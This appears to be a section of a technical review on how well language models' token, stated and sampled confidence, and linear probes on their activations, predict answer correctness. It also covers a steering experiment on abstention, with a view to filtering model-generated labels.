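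They then tested P(True) on the models' own answers to trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming tasks and a test of guessing a passage's last word. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples improved its calibration but did less for AUROC, so they mainly put the numbers on a better scale. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them helped on short answers, and less on long ones. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. (The same paper also trained models to predict whether they know an answer before giving one, a score called P(IK).)

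Models of every size were worse at judging their own answers than at judging those of smaller models. This may be because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible, or because smaller models make cruder mistakes. Either way, a model's success at spotting a weaker model's errors is a poor predictor of how well it will spot its own.

Developers fine-tune chat models on human feedback, and Kadavath and colleagues found that this made one such model's probabilities look very badly calibrated. Flattening all its probability distributions by the same factor largely fixed this on three tests. But people who used commercial chat models often couldn't see the probabilities, so they couldn't adjust them.

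Tian and colleagues therefore asked the models directly how confident they were. On three question-answering datasets, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. The researchers had no token probabilities for these models, so they estimated the probability of each answer from its frequency in ten samples. This means they compared stated confidence with a form of sample agreement, although others often cite the result as evidence that stated confidence beats token confidence.

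Kim and Kang describe two papers from 2024 that reached different conclusions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, by Xiong and colleagues, found that agreement among samples worked better than stated confidence. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, by Ni and colleagues, found that token confidence worked better on less common questions.

### The same answers after different prompts

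Kim and Kang's own experiment helps to explain the conflict. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model answered each question once, using the prompt from Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then kept that answer fixed, changed only the text before it, and measured the answer's token confidence each time.

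| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token confidence after the question, with "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence can appear to rank answers much better than token confidence when token confidence is measured after the bare question, but worse when it is measured with the original prompt. The AUROC of token confidence was higher with the original prompt in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, the better signal changed with the prompt, and the 95% intervals excluded a tie under both prompts. It also changed in five others, but the intervals were too wide to be sure.

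Average calibration error was similar for the two prompts only because they produced opposite errors of similar size. Token confidence was too low after the bare question in 18 of the 20 combinations and too high after the original prompt in all 20. The original prompt usually gave better calibration when the model's accuracy was above 50%, but never when it was below 50%. In eight combinations, whether stated or token confidence did better also depended on whether Kim and Kang compared them by ECE or AUROC.

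They then added the parts of the prompt one at a time. With "Guess:" at the start of the reply, the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.611. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.719, and the rest of the answer template raised it to 0.759. Adding the request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.757. The instruction to give a short guess probably helped because a model given only the question would often begin with a full sentence. The probability of a one-word answer would then depend on how the model would have phrased its reply as well as on whether it knows the answer.

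This explanation fits the multiple-choice results. When every prompt listed lettered options and asked for a letter, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by 0.043 on average and never changed the winner. Qwen3.5-9B was still sensitive to the prompt, with shifts of 0.173 and 0.122 on the two multiple-choice datasets. Most labelling jobs have a fixed set of labels, so they probably resemble multiple-choice questions more than open ones.

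The effect was just as large in four bigger open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it was smaller and less consistent in models without instruction tuning. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

They also reviewed twelve published studies, which contained fifteen comparisons between stated confidence and a score based on probabilities or samples. The probability or sample score came from a prompt that did not ask for confidence in nine comparisons, and from one that did in the other six. Readers had to infer the type of prompt in four of the fifteen. Token confidence did well for Ni and colleagues, who used a prompt that also asked about certainty, whereas stated confidence did well for Tian and colleagues, who appear to have sampled answers to the question alone. Both results are in the direction the experiment would predict, but sampling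 frequencies are not token probabilities, so the prompt probably explains only part of the disagreement.

A user who wants to filter a model's own labels should use the prompt that produced them both to measure token confidence and to set the cut-off. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that turned token confidence into calibrated probabilities after one prompt, then applied it after the other. Compared with a correction fitted to the right prompt, this raised the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other. These are large increases, since the properly fitted scores were only 0.196 and 0.170.

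### Whether the score depends on the answer at all

A confidence score could look useful even if the model judged only how hard the question is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated such a score in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Each question has a difficulty *d*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is correct with probability 1 − *d*. Every answer to a question gets the same score, *s* = 1 − *d*.

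Its AUROC follows from a short calculation. Easy questions produce more of the correct answers, so the scores of correct answers have density 2*s* and those of wrong answers have density 2(1 − *s*). A correct answer with score *s* therefore beats a random wrong one with probability 2*s* − *s*², and

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\int_0^1 2s\,(2s-s^2)\,ds=\tfrac43-\tfrac12=\tfrac56\approx0.83$$

The simulation gave the same 0.83, with an ECE of 0.01. This is an excellent score by the usual standards, better than most of the real scores in this section, but the simulated confidence is exactly the same for a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

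Such a score is still useful for deciding which questions to send to an expert, since the model makes more errors on hard questions. It can't help choose between two candidate labels for one item. It also works only when questions vary in difficulty, and its AUROC would be 0.5 in a pool where every item is equally hard. A high AUROC on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions may therefore overstate how well the score would work on a labelling job whose items are similarly difficult.

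To detect this, Xia and colleagues proposed three measures that don't require correct answers. Robustness is high when rewording the prompt doesn't change the confidence in an answer. Stability is high when differently worded answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. Sensitivity is high when answers with different meanings get different confidence. They tested ten methods, including token confidence, P(True) and stated confidence, on eleven models, among them GPT-4o and open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters. Most methods were robust and stable but had low sensitivity.

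The first two results offer limited reassurance, because a model that reports 99% confidence in every answer is also perfectly robust and stable. The robustness measure also averages changes in confidence, and even small changes can move an answer across a cut-off. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers of two recent commercial models fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words. The confidence changed by only 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

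Kim and Kang also found low sensitivity when they replaced the model's answer with one of their own and let the model write only the probability. A correct answer got on average 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs the two got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. The wording of a correct answer had a larger effect. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the dataset's main spelling of the answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted spelling. Correct answers in that other spelling got slightly less confidence than plausible wrong ones.

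On questions they had got wrong, the models also gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. This is a serious weakness for using stated confidence to check labels from elsewhere, because a model that made the same mistake as the labeller would tend to approve it. These results come from small models, and a stronger checker might do better.

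### Small models that are nearly always certain

Stated confidence fails in many small models because they give almost every answer the highest possible confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that between 87% and 97% of answers had this maximum, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. When the prompt asked for one of ten verbal categories instead of a number, most of the models could no longer answer properly, and their accuracy dropped from between 59% and 76% to below 5%. One model kept an accuracy of 65% with the same prompt, so the problem may be that prompt's particular wording.

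Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57.2% correctly and gave maximum confidence on 97.7%. Keeping only the answers with maximum confidence would remove 23. Even if all 23 were wrong, only 58.5% of the remaining 977 answers would be correct.

The entropy of the model's first answer token was more informative than its stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.701 compared with 0.554. This entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first words. Both measures take one model call, so anyone who labels with a small open model and can see its token probabilities has little reason to rely on its stated confidence.

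Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample "self-consistency", but that score appears to count how many of the ten samples matched the answer key, not how many matched each other. It can't be compared with the other scores, because nobody labelling new questions has an answer key. On a separate set of 2,000 questions, the model was right all ten times on 48.2% and wrong all ten times on 36.5%. Asking again rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, although the wrong answers may differ from each other and so reveal the model's uncertainty.

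Small reasoning models still tend to state high confidence when they are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

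### Larger reasoning models and repeated samples

Stated confidence is more useful in mid-sized reasoning models, and repeated sampling improves it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models answered each question, drawn from 17 tasks, up to ten times. When there were several samples, the researchers took the most common answer and averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave it. They also tested a combined score, the unweighted average of this mean confidence and sample agreement. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three models.

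| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science, health, economics and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In every row, combining the two signals over two samples works better than using either one alone over eight. Two samples may agree by chance, and one stated confidence may be too high, but these errors often occur on different questions. Increasing the number of samples from two to eight improves the combined result by a further 0.02 to 0.04.

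Some subjects were exceptions to these averages. Stated confidence did poorly on law, with an AUROC of 0.574 from one sample and 0.594 from eight, while agreement over eight samples reached 0.668. Agreement also did better than stated confidence on physics and on 60 problems from the AIME. The signal that works best on mathematics may therefore not be the best one for a team that labels, for example, contracts or legal advice.

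Two other results complicate the case for combining signals. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that on Qwen2.5-14B, stated and token confidence rose and fell together in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. The link between stated confidence and an entropy score was weaker and often ran in the wrong direction. A second signal adds less information if it moves with the first, and if the two contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong. The only way to know whether a given combination helps is to test it on checked answers.

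Meyer and colleagues tried a similar combination on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, using 99 questions from TriviaQA. They asked each model for an answer and its confidence, asked for P(True) as a number in a second call, and then drew three more answers to measure agreement.

| AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.937 | 0.956 |
| P(True), as a stated number | 0.959 | 0.920 |
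| Agreement with three more samples | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.926 | 0.973 |

The average helped one model and hurt the other, and neither change was statistically reliable. Sonnet made eight errors and DeepSeek nine, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower AUROC by more than 0.1. The small differences in the table are therefore too small to support any conclusion. Agreement's weak result is easier to believe because the individual errors show a cause. In six of the 17, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer.

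Even so, one extra line of output from Sonnet or DeepSeek was enough to rank their answers with most of the errors near the bottom, while Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence was barely better than chance on questions from the same dataset.

### Frontier models on harder work

Trivia is easy for current models, and results on difficult questions are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about physical scenes, exact arithmetic, the wording of famous books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale, and its more confident answers were right more often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave confidences of either about 25% or more than 80%, and had a Brier score of 0.367. Five of the 15 models had worse scores than the 0.1875 expected from random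 guessing with 25% confidence.

More reasoning seemed to help somewhat. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, some or all of that gain may come from better answers rather than from confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* also found that a model's size mattered more than how new it was. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models tested and the worst calibrated.

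*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models on questions that they had to research as agents. In the version with the evidence buried, GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its mean confidence in them was 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right, so about 22 were wrong. Four of the five answers with a confidence between 60 and 89 were also wrong. An expert who checked only those five would have corrected four errors and missed the 22 or so among the high-confidence answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers more widely over the confidence scale.

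Longer tasks are harder still. Lin and colleagues asked agents built on four models how confident they were at several points during tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks, so they recommend measuring calibration at several points.

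For judging, the task closest to labelling, the evidence is encouraging but indirect. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models decide whether statements were faithful to a source text. The verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence better than those of each company's earlier model. This makes the stated confidence a more accurate summary of the verdict, but a verdict can match the stated confidence and still be wrong.

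Almost all the evidence on frontier models is about stated confidence, with a little on sampling. The detailed work on token confidence used open models, mostly small ones, because researchers can see their token probabilities.

### From a benchmark to a pool of unlabelled questions

All these comparisons of accuracy depend on an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand. Automatic marking had found 14 errors by DeepSeek, but four of those answers were correct and one was to a question whose answer is disputed. Of Sonnet's 12 apparent errors, three were correct answers and one was to the same disputed question. So about a third of the apparent errors were not clear errors. A correct answer that the key marks as wrong looks like a confident error, and such answers make up a larger share of the apparent errors of better models.

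Many benchmarks also report the wrong quantity for choosing which answers to label. Scale AI, which helps run the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, ranks models by accuracy and publishes a calibration error based on their stated confidence. A model can have a low calibration error and still be unable to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct.

A good AUROC is more relevant, but it gives an isolated mistake about one boxer the same weight as each of 50 answers that repeat the same misconception. None of the comparisons described here involved training a student on the answers that each signal selected. A team choosing a signal for a particular labelling job would do better to check the signals on a few hundred random items from its own pool, using its own prompt, than to rely on a benchmark ranking.

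## Tests of confidence read from a model's internal activations

Stated confidence and token confidence both depend on how a model words its output. A probe uses the activations directly, so it could detect information that doesn't appear in the text. It also needs only one pass through the model, whereas sample agreement may need ten complete answers.

### Building a correctness probe

A researcher starts with questions that have known answers, runs the model on them, and saves the activation vector at one chosen token and layer for each question. After marking each answer right or wrong, the researcher fits a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the vector, then tests it on new questions. For a vector *h*, the probe computes

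$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. If *w·h + b* is 0, the probe gives the answer a 50% chance of being correct; if it is 2, the chance is 88%. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

$$-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term penalises large weights, which matters because activation vectors are long. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, had 2,560 numbers per question and only about 355 training questions. With more numbers than questions, a linear probe can nearly always separate the right answers from the wrong ones in its training data, even if someone assigned the marks at random. Only the result on new questions means anything.

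Choosing the layer that does best on the test questions can also inflate a result. Di Cicco tried eight layers, but chose the layer and the penalty *λ* using only the training questions, tested once on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for 50 random splits. If the data contain several answers to one question, they all need to go in the same set, training or test. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results partly because related items appeared in both sets.

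A simpler probe skips the regression. It takes the average vector for right answers and the average for wrong ones, and uses the direction between them:

$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

with *μ* halfway between the two averages. The score is positive when *h* is closer to the average for right answers. It can rank answers, but it isn't a probability until someone calibrates it.

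### Before the answer or after it

If the researcher takes the vector at the last token of the question, every answer to that question gets the same score, because the model has not yet written anything. The advantage is that the researcher can compute the score without having the model generate an answer.

At the last token of the answer, the activations also depend on what the model wrote, so the probe can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. But it may only be detecting features that are visible in the text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models to write the conclusion of a logical argument. The models often failed by writing fragments, and ten simple features of the answer's text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the activations did. For a 4-billion-parameter model,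 the AUROC was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the probe.

A researcher can also take the vector partway through the reasoning, but the model may already have stated its answer by that point. Kirin at first cut each text just before the final answer line. A later check of 1,557 answers found that 56% had stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one.

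### Probes that see only the question

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested question-only probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the difference-of-means probe to trivia questions and applied it unchanged to other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also trained a text classifier on the same trivia questions, using embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) from a separate company instead of the model's activations. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models.

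| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on trivia but lost much of its accuracy elsewhere. The probe stayed accurate on most of the other factual questions and on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?". No method worked on GSM8K, where even Llama 3.3 70B's probe, the best on trivia, was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.499.

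Fitting the probe to more trivia questions didn't help with GSM8K. But probes fitted to each dataset separately generally did reasonably well on new questions from it, so the problem seems to be transfer between datasets. The directions the researchers found on the smaller datasets were mostly nearly perpendicular to each other. Someone who wants to filter mathematical labels should therefore fit the probe to mathematical questions, despite the good result on simple arithmetic.

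The comparison with stated confidence somewhat favors the probe, because several of these models gave stated confidence that was no better than chance, which is common in small models. The largest model did better, and on arithmetic its stated confidence beat its probe, 0.913 to 0.835. The probe studies in this section used models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a probe would improve on the stated confidence of a current frontier model.

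Scores on individual questions suggest that the probe partly measures how familiar a subject is. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave 1892 instead of 1882 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of Winnie-the-Pooh. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" usually had very low scores.

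### Is it only difficulty?

Hard questions are often recognisable, for example because they are long, mention obscure people or require many steps. A probe could learn to detect these features without learning anything about what the particular model knows. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, difficulty alone gave an AUROC of 0.83, which suggests that a probe could score well this way.

Di Cicco's study of code tested one such feature, prompt length. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming tasks and passed the tests on 40.1% of them. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which tasks it would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. To remove length from the activations, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. A probe on what was left still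 reached 0.842.

Prompt length therefore explains little of the result, but it was the only feature the study controlled for. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a short prompt can describe a very hard problem. The model also had to finish within 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have detected which tasks need long programs. A good next test would be to measure how well the benchmark's own difficulty ratings predict success. The reported margin of ±0.008 is too narrow for new tasks because it comes from reshuffling the same 444 tasks.

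A more general control is to use a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used the activations of one model reading a question to predict whether another model would answer it correctly. On five sets of factual and mathematical questions, these activations usually worked about as well as those of the answering model. So when a question-only probe beats a text classifier, it may not be detecting private knowledge. A language model's activations may represent the question better than the classifier's embeddings do.

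However, the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, which could hide a real difference. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that only one of the two models got right, since difficulty that affects both equally can't explain those. A model's own activations now had a small advantage on factual questions, at most 0.034 in AUROC (averaged over layers) when the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter model. There was no consistent advantage on mathematics.

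People who use closed models may not need the model's own activations to predict whether its answers are correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a language model on records of which questions many models had answered correctly. The trained model predicted other models' correctness as well as its own, and its predictions were better than much larger models' self-reported confidence.

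### Reading the first steps of reasoning

Kirin used a probe partway through the reasoning, which allows a stricter test of the difficulty objection. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered synthetic logic questions, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to judge as true, false or unknown. The probe used activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only for texts where a detector had found no answer yet.

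The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence and 0.641 for a classifier that counted words and letter sequences in the same text. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, but the probe's advantage over the word-count classifier was statistically reliable.

Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model, as a stronger text classifier. It scored 0.770 on the same tokens, which closed the gap with the probe. The tie may be fragile, because DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin changed the rule for deciding which answer counted as final, while the probe's stayed at 0.777. A probe that beats a word-count classifier isn't relying on vocabulary alone, but the information it uses may still be in the text.

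Kirin then collected 1,164 new questions to test difficulty. A baseline that used token confidence and six facts about each question, including its length and the number of steps in the proof, had an AUROC of 0.681. The activations had an AUROC of 0.683. Combining the two raised it to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero. The baseline was demanding because one of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know in practice.

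Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Among 73 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it detects something besides difficulty. It may be detecting how soon an answer reaches its conclusion, since the wrong answer concluded sooner in most pairs and the probe did little better than chance on the rest. The word-count classifier did as well as the probe across all 73 pairs, at 75%.

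The result has not held up elsewhere so far. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K, and in 57% on another version of the same model. Neither figure is reliably different from chance.

### Errors that a probe shares with the model

If a probe detects familiarity, it should fail when a model is wrong about something familiar. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found this pattern. In their example, a model's association between Barack Obama and Chicago may lead it to say both that he studied there, which is correct, and that he was born there, which is wrong.

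To find these errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name in the question and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer depended on an association with the name. For Llama 3 8B, existing detectors separated correct answers from these association-based errors with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors.

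An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. About 84% of Llama's errors were of the kind that is easier to detect. A detector that scored 0.90 on those and 0.58 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of about 0.85. Errors from associations were more common for well-known subjects, where they made up about 29% of errors, and people probably ask about those subjects more often.

Probes on activations taken after the answer can also track the model's judgement of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether their answers were correct, and kept the cases where a model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher. Lu fitted a difference-of-means probe on mathematics questions and applied it to questions about films, then did the reverse.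 In all eight tests, the probe more often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher, with an AUROC for that ordering between 0.567 and 0.874.

Lu selected these cases because the models' judgements were wrong, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. They do show that a probe trained on correctness labels can still make confident errors, because right answers and endorsed answers mostly overlap and the probe can learn either property.

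Kirin reports a more encouraging result on 1,855 logic answers, each of which matched all the model's other usable answers to the same question. Sample agreement can't rank these answers, but the probe separated the 36 wrong ones from the rest with an AUROC of 0.69. Across the full set of answers, however, the probe did not measurably improve a score that combined agreement, token confidence, length and facts about the question.

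### What a probe costs

Applying a probe takes almost no computation once the model has run. Fitting one requires labelled questions, though not always many. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got useful results from 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. A team already buying a few hundred expert labels to set a threshold could use some of them to fit a probe, if it keeps the rest for testing.

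These tests need accurate labels for which answers are correct. When Villuri and colleagues replaced a keyword-matching rule with two strong language models as judges, the share of answers marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and different predictors performed best. A careless rule marks answers partly on how they look, and a probe can learn the rule's mistakes.

The user also needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. A probe often has to be refitted for a new kind of task, as the chess probe of Uzunoğlu and colleagues and the failures on GSM8K show.

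For yes-or-no labels, token probabilities are worth trying before a probe. Villuri and colleagues gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" achieved an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the cut-off for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score gap.

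### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract information about correctness from a model's activations, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. For example, the model that answered yes 1,200 times didn't distinguish valid from invalid conclusions in its answers, although its activations did.

Acting on a probe's warning doesn't necessarily help either. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) trained a probe on models' activations from before and after they asked a question about their own unfinished solution to a mathematics problem. When the probe and a separate scoring model flagged a solution as weak, the model got an answer to its question, usually from a copy of itself, and rewrote the step. The warnings were informative, since about half of the 539 flagged solutions were for problems that the model had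 originally got wrong. Yet average accuracy on the flagged problems rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points on problems where all five original attempts had been wrong, but it fell by 13.8 points on those where all five had been right, which were much more common.

An expert can use a probe's score to decide which labels to check, whether or not the model itself uses the signal. The model's use of the signal matters when the aim is to strengthen it so that the model becomes more accurate or more likely to report its uncertainty. Kirin added directions derived from probes to the activations, a technique called activation steering, and found no consistent change in success. Those tests were small, and a direction that predicts correctness may not be the one that affects it. Finding out whether a model uses its internal confidence requires experiments that change the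 activations and measure the effect on its behaviour.

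## Experiments that change a model's internal confidence

### How activation steering works

In activation steering, a researcher changes a model's activations while it works and observes what happens to its behaviour. The researcher first runs the model on many questions and records its activations. They then average the vectors from trials where the model was confident, do the same for trials where it wasn't, and subtract the second average from the first. When the model handles a new question, they add a multiple *α* of this difference to its activations *h* at a chosen layer:

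$$v=\mu_{\text{high}}-\mu_{\text{low}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive *α* pushes the model towards its high-confidence state and a negative one pushes it towards its low-confidence state.

A probe can use the same difference of averages, but it only detects a correlation. For example, it could use activations that represent the topic to predict that a model will decline questions about obscure prizes, even if confidence played no part in the decision. Steering changes only the activations and keeps the question the same, so any change in behaviour must come from the intervention. The added vector may still contain more than confidence, because confident and unconfident trials can differ in other ways.

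### Deciding whether to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) used steering to test whether confidence affects a model's decision to abstain, or decline to answer. The test set was 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, each rewritten with four answer options.

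In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded token confidence and rescaled it to match accuracy on separate questions. In another call, they asked the models to state their confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The second phase added a fifth option, declining to answer, which GPT-4o chose for 56.6% of the questions. The less confident it had been in the first phase, the more often it declined in the second. According to the fitted curve, it was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence. The change was gradual, and the curve implies that GPT-4o would decline about 73% of questions at 57% confidence and 27% at 97%. The threshold is uncertain, since the published coefficients for a simpler curve, with confidence as the only predictor, put it near 56%. But confidence predicted abstention far better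 than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily it could be answered from Wikipedia.

This raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer. Someone who used those answers as training labels would have lost more than half the questions, and 31% of the remaining labels would still have been wrong.

The third phase tested whether the model's internal confidence affects how often it declines to answer, using Gemma 3 27B because its activations are available. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector couldn't simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. On 500 other questions, Gemma declined about 28% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest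 steering towards high confidence.

The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from shifting the model's confidence, and 26% from changing how it turned a given level of confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks because they measured confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the option to decline. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a large enough shift in this difference changes the decision by definition. The steering vector also came from trials selected by that difference, so it may partly be a direction for declining rather than for confidence. The experiment clearly shows that these activations affect abstention, but it is weaker evidence that they do so by representing confidence.

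In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence affected whether it declined about as much as the threshold did. It was also more cautious than instructed, declining half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%. The original instruction barely changed Gemma's behavior, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

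### What drives the decision and what tracks the truth

A language model could base its decisions on its confidence even if that confidence were not a good guide to whether it is right. The first two columns of numbers below show how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones in the first phase. The last two show how well a statistical model of abstention fitted the second-phase decisions using that score and facts about the question. Fit is measured by a pseudo-R², where 0 means the fit is no better than one based only on how often the language model declines.

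| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Fit to abstention, stated | Fit to abstention, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.147 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.125 | 0.121 |

Stated confidence was clearly worse than token confidence at identifying correct answers in all four models, and barely better than chance in Gemma. But it predicted abstention about as well as token confidence in GPT-4o and Qwen, and better in Gemma. Combining the two scores predicted abstention better than using either alone.

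A probe on Gemma's activations at the steered position, just before the answer, predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Once the researchers accounted for stated and token confidence, the probe's correctness score no longer helped predict abstention, but the activations still contained a lot of other information about whether Gemma would decline to answer. Steering therefore changed a signal that strongly affects behaviour but is only weakly related to correctness.

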